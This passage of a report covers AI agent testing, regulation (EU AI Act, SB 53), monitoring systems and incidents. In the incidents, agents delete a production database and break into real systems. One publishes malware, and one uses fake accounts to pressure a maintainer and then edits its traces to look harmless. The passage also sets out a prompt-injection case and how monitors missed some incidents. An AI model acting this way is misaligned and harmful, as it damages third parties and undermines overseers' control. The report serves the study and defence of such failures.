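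The objection is convincing insofar as it concerns substituting one kind of evidence for the other. A certificate and a behavioural test provide different information, and a buyer needs both. The vendors are right that the customer has to set the limits, but a customer can't set them sensibly without knowing how often the agent fails. If the vendor's template obeyed one planted instruction in 1,000, the shop might let it issue small refunds on its own. If the template obeyed one in 20, the shop probably wouldn't. Seven of the 13 enterprise agents came with descriptions of safeguards that customers could add but no documented sandbox, so many buyers had to choose safeguards without either kind of evidence.

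### Legal duties in December 2026

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting has not been enough and that governments may need to require reporting. Several governments already do, but their testing rules apply mainly to models, while the largest gaps in the Index concern finished products.

| Rules | Who must comply | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation; for the most advanced models, also testing and incident reports | Enforceable since August 2026 |
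| EU AI Act, transparency | Product developers and deployers | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and labelling AI content | In force since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Product developers, deployers, importers and distributors | Risk management, human oversight and others | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Published safety framework, report at each release, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
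| Great American AI Act | Model developers | A federal framework that would override state laws on model development | Discussion draft |

#### The EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities or for companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Article 55 of the AI Act requires them to evaluate these models, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents.

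The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Model developers can use the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that companies must meet the labelling duties whether or not they sign.

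The EU's transparency rules also apply to products: a chatbot or other interactive system must tell users that they are dealing with AI. In the Index, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of doing so by default, and enterprise platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. The rule should change that for users in the EU, but it does not require testing.

The rules for high-risk systems would come closer to requiring tests of a finished agent. They cover certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and would probably not apply to the shop's refund agent. The duties include risk management, data quality and human oversight, and fall on deployers as well as developers, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2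 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and Help Net Security.

CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone oversees a system whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT Agent is one such system. For Breeze, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI's model and a national authority would generally supervise HubSpot's product, so responsibility is divided among regulators, as Staufer and colleagues found it was among companies. The AI Office has opened a channel for companies to report the developer of a model they build on, which could help a company such as HubSpot if OpenAI gave it too little information.

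#### California's SB 53

California's law applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card.

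SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they write themselves, but it doesn't prescribe particular tests. This gives the public a way to hold a company to its promises, but a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. A California Assembly analysis calls the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed.

The law also lets a developer remove trade secrets or security details from its published documents, but the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or fails to report an incident. That is at most 0.2% of revenue for any company large enough to face the penalty, so the penalty for a single violation is much smaller than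 the EU's maximum fine.

In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to others, so the term covers a developer's release but not a shop's use of an agent. The law places no duties on the shop, or on HubSpot unless it trains a model of that size. As written, the law also appears to let OpenAI build a new agent around an unchanged model without publishing a new report, even though new tools and permissions can make the agent much more dangerous.

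#### An incident below the reporting threshold

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and most qualifying events involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring also qualifies, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

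California's SB 53 is intended to give the state early evidence of danger, but it did not require a report on one of the most serious agent incidents of the year, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the local news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) defends SB 53 as a first step but wants California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

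In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, even one of the most open developers published at most about a third of such incidents. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the hack.

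The suit could lead other companies to disclose less. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, and a company that publishes little gives prosecutors fewer statements to challenge. This is an argument for requiring every developer to publish the same information, so that none can lower its legal risk by disclosing less.

#### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that set rules for the most advanced models on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In December 2026, California lawmakers introduced further bills, including some on independent oversight of developers.

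None of the proposals in Congress to regulate advanced AI has become law. One of them, the Great American AI Act, is a bipartisan discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that it would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws specifically on AI model development. It could therefore conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements. State rules on how a shop or a bank uses an agent might well remain in force, because the override is limited to model development.

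## Monitoring after release and what incidents have shown

Tests before release can't cover every situation an agent will meet, so developers and deployers also monitor agents in use. Monitoring also supports laws that require incident reports, since these work only if someone notices the incident.

### How monitoring works

Suppose the shop's refund agent now handles all 2,000 weekly return requests, and an update to its model makes it occasionally refund the wrong card. The shop could catch and correct the fault in six steps:

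1. The scaffold records a trace of every run, along with the versions of the model and instructions. Without the versions, the shop couldn't connect the fault to the update.
2. Ordinary software checks each action against fixed rules and flags any refund to a card that the customer didn't use for the order. A second model reads the trace for faults that are hard to express as rules, such as promising a refund after the payment system has returned an error.
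3. Employees review the flagged runs and a random sample of the others.
4. A program groups similar runs and complaints, which might reveal that most of the wrong refunds involve orders paid with two cards.
5. A severe flag, or an unusual number of mild ones, alerts the employee on duty.
6. The employee switches off the refund tool, gives the work back to staff and restores the previous version. The traces show which customers the shop still has to repay.

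When faults are rare, most flags are false alarms. Suppose the agent mishandles 10 of the 2,000 requests, and the automatic checks catch 80% of faulty runs and wrongly flag 2% of good ones. Employees then receive about 48 flagged runs a week, eight of them faulty, and the checks miss two faulty runs. If employees also read 50 random unflagged runs, they have about a 5% chance each week of finding at least one of those two. The sample is therefore unlikely to catch any particular fault, but over several months it shows roughly how many faults the checks miss.

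Model developers also group records to protect privacy. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, has a model summarise each conversation without personal details, groups similar summaries and hides groups that come from too few customers. Staff can then spot trends, such as many people asking for help with a new kind of fraud, without reading anyone's messages. The method would not reveal a one-off incident in which an agent deletes a database.

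A monitor can check an action before it runs or read the whole trace afterwards. Checking first can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down, and the monitor can't take the agent's later actions into account. Reading the trace afterwards lets the monitor consider all the actions together, but by then money or data may already be lost.

#### Who can see what

Companies that share the work of running an agent also see different parts of it.

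| Who | What they can usually see | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its model, across many customers | Which calls belong to one task, and what happened afterwards |
| Product developer | Whole runs in its own product | The customer's own rules and later complaints |
| Deployer | Whole tasks, business records and complaints | The model's internal activity and similar faults at other companies |
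| Outsiders | Effects on their own systems | That an agent caused them |

A model developer that sees only individual calls to the model can miss harm that builds up over several. Reading an order, changing the stored card and issuing a refund are ordinary actions for a shop's agent, and the shop that deployed it may be the only one able to tell that the customer never asked for the change. But if a planted instruction caused the change, the shop can't know that the same instruction has fooled agents at 50 other businesses.

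### What developers report about their monitors

OpenAI runs a monitor on the coding agents its employees use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. None reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, and safety and security staff reviewed them. Many of these conversations came from employees deliberately testing the monitor.

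That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, but the rate depends on where OpenAI set the threshold. In the tests for GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI's monitor raised a serious flag about once per 1,600 replayed Codex tasks. Comparing the two rates doesn't show whether agents became better or worse, because the models, tasks and severity scales differ. The alert counts also don't show how many alerts were false alarms.

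OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches cases that nobody noticed. If there were 20 such reports, for example, a monitor with a true catch rate of about 86% could still have flagged them all. Employees also probably report the most obvious misbehaviour, which should be the easiest for a monitor to catch.

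By October 2026 OpenAI had several layers of monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews the agent's work, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. With layers, checks that use few resources can cover everything, and more intensive ones can cover only the suspicious cases. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Only the audits can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors miss.

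Anthropic monitored tests less closely than its own staff's use of agents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of traces afterwards. It has since added a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

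Reviewers also need to take automatic flags seriously. Anthropic found that some of its staff had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use too long. These warnings concerned training rather than deployed agents, but a shop employee reviewing an agent's flags could easily make the same mistake after closing 40 false alarms.

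### Four incidents in 2025 and 2026

#### Replit: a deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create and host software online. The agent could run commands on the app's live database. Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

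Lemkin discovered the loss while working with the agent and published screenshots. According to the agent's output, a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. After any such accident, checking the platform's own backups is safer than relying on the agent's output.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Lemkin had instructed the agent correctly, but with the access Replit had given it, nothing else protected the data.

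#### Comet: instructions in a web page

Perplexity's Comet agent can act in any account the user has signed in to. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported that its researchers had hidden instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent followed the instructions instead. It fetched a login code from the user's email and posted it in a public reply. An attacker could have used the code to take over the user's Perplexity account.

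This was a demonstration, and Brave did not report any victims. Its researchers found the flaw in their own testing and told Perplexity in July. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. Brave published the details once a later fix appeared to work, then added that Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this type of attack. Brave has a commercial interest in Comet's weaknesses, but the demonstration was specific enough for anyone to check.

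#### Claude Opus 4.7: a real company's records

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment left the connection open. The models ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards.

One test asked Claude Opus 4.7 to retrieve secret data from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In four runs the model attacked the real company, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the model could reach the company's systems. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

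Anthropic discovered the incident only when it searched about 141,000 traces, after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test. Anthropic now asks partners to seal test environments, monitor runs live and state explicitly which targets are in scope. It also recommends telling models "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the second statement, if false, can lead a model to doubt that the systems it finds are real.

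#### Claude Mythos 5: a malicious software package

In another of the misconfigured tests, Claude Mythos 5 reached PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. It published three versions of a malicious package, and 15 systems installed the package. One of those systems leaked login credentials, which the model used to enter a real security company's database.

Anthropic found this run in the same search. At first the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures and reported that Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards concluding that nothing was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Making the evidence clearer did not meaningfully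 change the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

The first search had also missed some traces. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, about seven months old, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The company then scanned about 481 million traces for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. That is fairly strong evidence about the traces scanned, but most came from training and testing rather than from customers' use.

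#### Which monitors would have caught them

Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it disclosed in July. In the third, an internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

| Monitor | When it works | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for tests | Before a tool call runs | Catches this behaviour reliably |
| Cyber classifiers in Claude Fable 5 | While the model is in use | Would have blocked all three |
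| Claude Code's auto mode | Before riskier actions | Would have blocked two |
| New monitor that reads the model's reasoning | After the run | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

The monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the most worrying case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. The live monitor's result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic built that monitor in response to these incidents. A better test would use incidents that its designers had not seen.

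### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Staff left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as AISI usually did in such tests. They ran seven models a total of 122 times, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two in a single run by Sol.

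#### What Mythos 5 did

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets someone through software they use. It researched the people who maintained a public software project on GitHub and submitted a malicious change to the code. It then created several fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

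It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. In another case, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it had left there.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test, but it acknowledges that several of the attacks failed only because people were vigilant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's unauthorised actions did affect real people and organisations.

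AISI's general security monitoring flagged the incident after three days, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nobody had set up monitoring of the agents themselves. AISI contacted the people affected and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Besides restricting internet access and working on live monitoring, AISI has searched about 40,000 past traces for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

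#### Replaying the attack with different evidence

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas", as if they belonged to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a scaffold periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while other software simulated the results of its tool calls.

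The researchers also asked Mythos 5 directly whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm a real person. With about four additions, it acknowledged more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When it continued the task without being asked these questions, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

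Mistaken identity therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model could answer a direct question correctly and still act against that answer in the middle of a long task. Deployers shouldn't assume that an agent will stay within a limit just because it can explain the limit correctly when asked.

The explicit prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks. The researchers put it in the summary of earlier work, but an operator would normally put it in the main instructions, where it might have more effect.

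Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

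#### Biased reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it carry on with the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human developers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model did.

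This one-sidedness is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, most arguments that the maintainer was real would have been valid, and the researchers had little chance of finding invalid ones. As the task went on, Mythos 5 claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. That trend is a better sign of bias, and Anthropic's experiment with separate copies of the model also suggests it.

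#### Eight models in 100 scenarios

To test whether the behaviour was specific to one incident, the researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. In each, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. It also lists the main reason found in each model's reasoning when it did not try.

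| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
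| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's clean result is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. A model that stops only because it can't open an account may continue once it becomes more capable or the third-party website becomes easier to use. Opus 4.8's measured rate may also be too low, because the model often reached its text limit before finishing.

The rates depend heavily on the simulation. Astra went after outside targets in 12% of runs in an earlier version of AISI's test, compared with 32% in the later one. In Anthropic's own simulation of a misconfigured test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. Mythos 5 had the highest rate in both companies' simulations, at roughly 80% in Anthropic's. The finding that Mythos 5 was the worst of the models tested is therefore much more reliable than any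 single percentage.

#### Better training or better test recognition?

Newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on why. In its September analysis, Anthropic attributes the difference to changes in training and offers some evidence: adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

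AISI's researchers aren't convinced that training explains the whole improvement. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its behaviour. The newer Claude models did so much more often, and may have behaved better for that reason. Both explanations could be partly right, and these experiments can't separate them.

Astra's result has a different problem, which is that its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that this may have driven some of Astra's behaviour, but they remain concerned.

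### Disputes over who was at fault

When an agent causes harm, its developer, the company that configured it and the person who gave the instructions can each blame the others. AISI accepts that its design choices and settings partly enabled the behaviour in its test. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still attacked outsiders.

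Under the same conditions, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs, Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44 runs. The settings made the harm possible, but the choice of model had a large effect on whether it happened. The nine Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions were not fully independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

The operator's instructions matter too. Astra's attack rate was much lower when they explicitly banned internet access. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin said.

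Training is harder to assess from outside. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to a greater degree than the company's ordinary models did. This shows that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

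AISI points out that the models it tested are not commercially available in the same configuration. The incident is therefore limited evidence about ordinary customers' agents, which run with safeguards and are rarely told to attack anything. It is more relevant to the organisations that Anthropic has approved to use Mythos 5, because they also run it without the cyber safeguards.

### Incident reports as evidence

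An incident report can prove that a failure is possible, and a good one shows how it happened. Estimating how often it happens also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. AISI could do this for its 122 runs. Nobody has a comparable count for all the people who have let a coding agent work on a live database, so we can't estimate a failure rate for Replit's agent from Lemkin's loss.

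Reporting is also uneven. Lemkin had a large audience, and Brave had an incentive to criticise a competitor. A small shop whose agent refunds the wrong cards will probably repay its customers and tell no one else. Most of the serious incidents disclosed in 2026 come from safety tests, where companies keep detailed traces and later search them. This may make testing look more dangerous than it is compared with ordinary use. California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 test incidents, which suggests that even the record of testing is incomplete.

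Early reports can be wrong about causes, as Anthropic's July explanation was. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents independently and has access to traces and employees. Its findings should carry more weight than a company's first account, because METR has less to lose from an unflattering conclusion.

#### Incident databases

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, a public collection of submissions and press reports. Its editors group reports about the same event into one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that finds incidents automatically in news articles. People can use both to check whether a particular kind of failure has happened before. For example, a shop about to give an agent access to its live database could find the Replit case in minutes.

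Neither database can provide an incident rate. A rise in entries could mean more failures, more agents or more journalists interested in AI. Press reports tend to leave out details an engineer would need, such as the agent's permissions and its exact instructions. A more useful database would record these in the same form for every incident, along with the number of similar runs that went well.

Security databases cover software flaws. The widely used CVE list gives each publicly known flaw a number, whether or not anyone has exploited it. It includes some flaws in agent products, but when an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a file, there may be no software flaw to list.

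#### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses before criminals use them. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that could get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten dangerous biology and chemistry questions.

Bug bounties work well for ordinary software because a researcher can usually reproduce the fault and the company can fix it permanently. A prompt injection, however, may work only some of the time, and a fix may only lower its success rate, as Perplexity's incomplete first fix for Comet suggests. Companies therefore need to decide how reliably an attack must work to earn a reward, and to retest with new variations after each fix. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how to adapt software flaw reporting to AI safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

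Bounties mostly reward people for making an agent misbehave, so they are less likely to uncover failures that happen without an attack, such as Replit's, or faults that appear only after 30 hours of work on an impossible task. Some schemes, including OpenAI's for ChatGPT Agent, also require participants to keep their findings confidential. The developer can fix the weakness, but a business that uses another company's agent with the same weakness may never hear about it.
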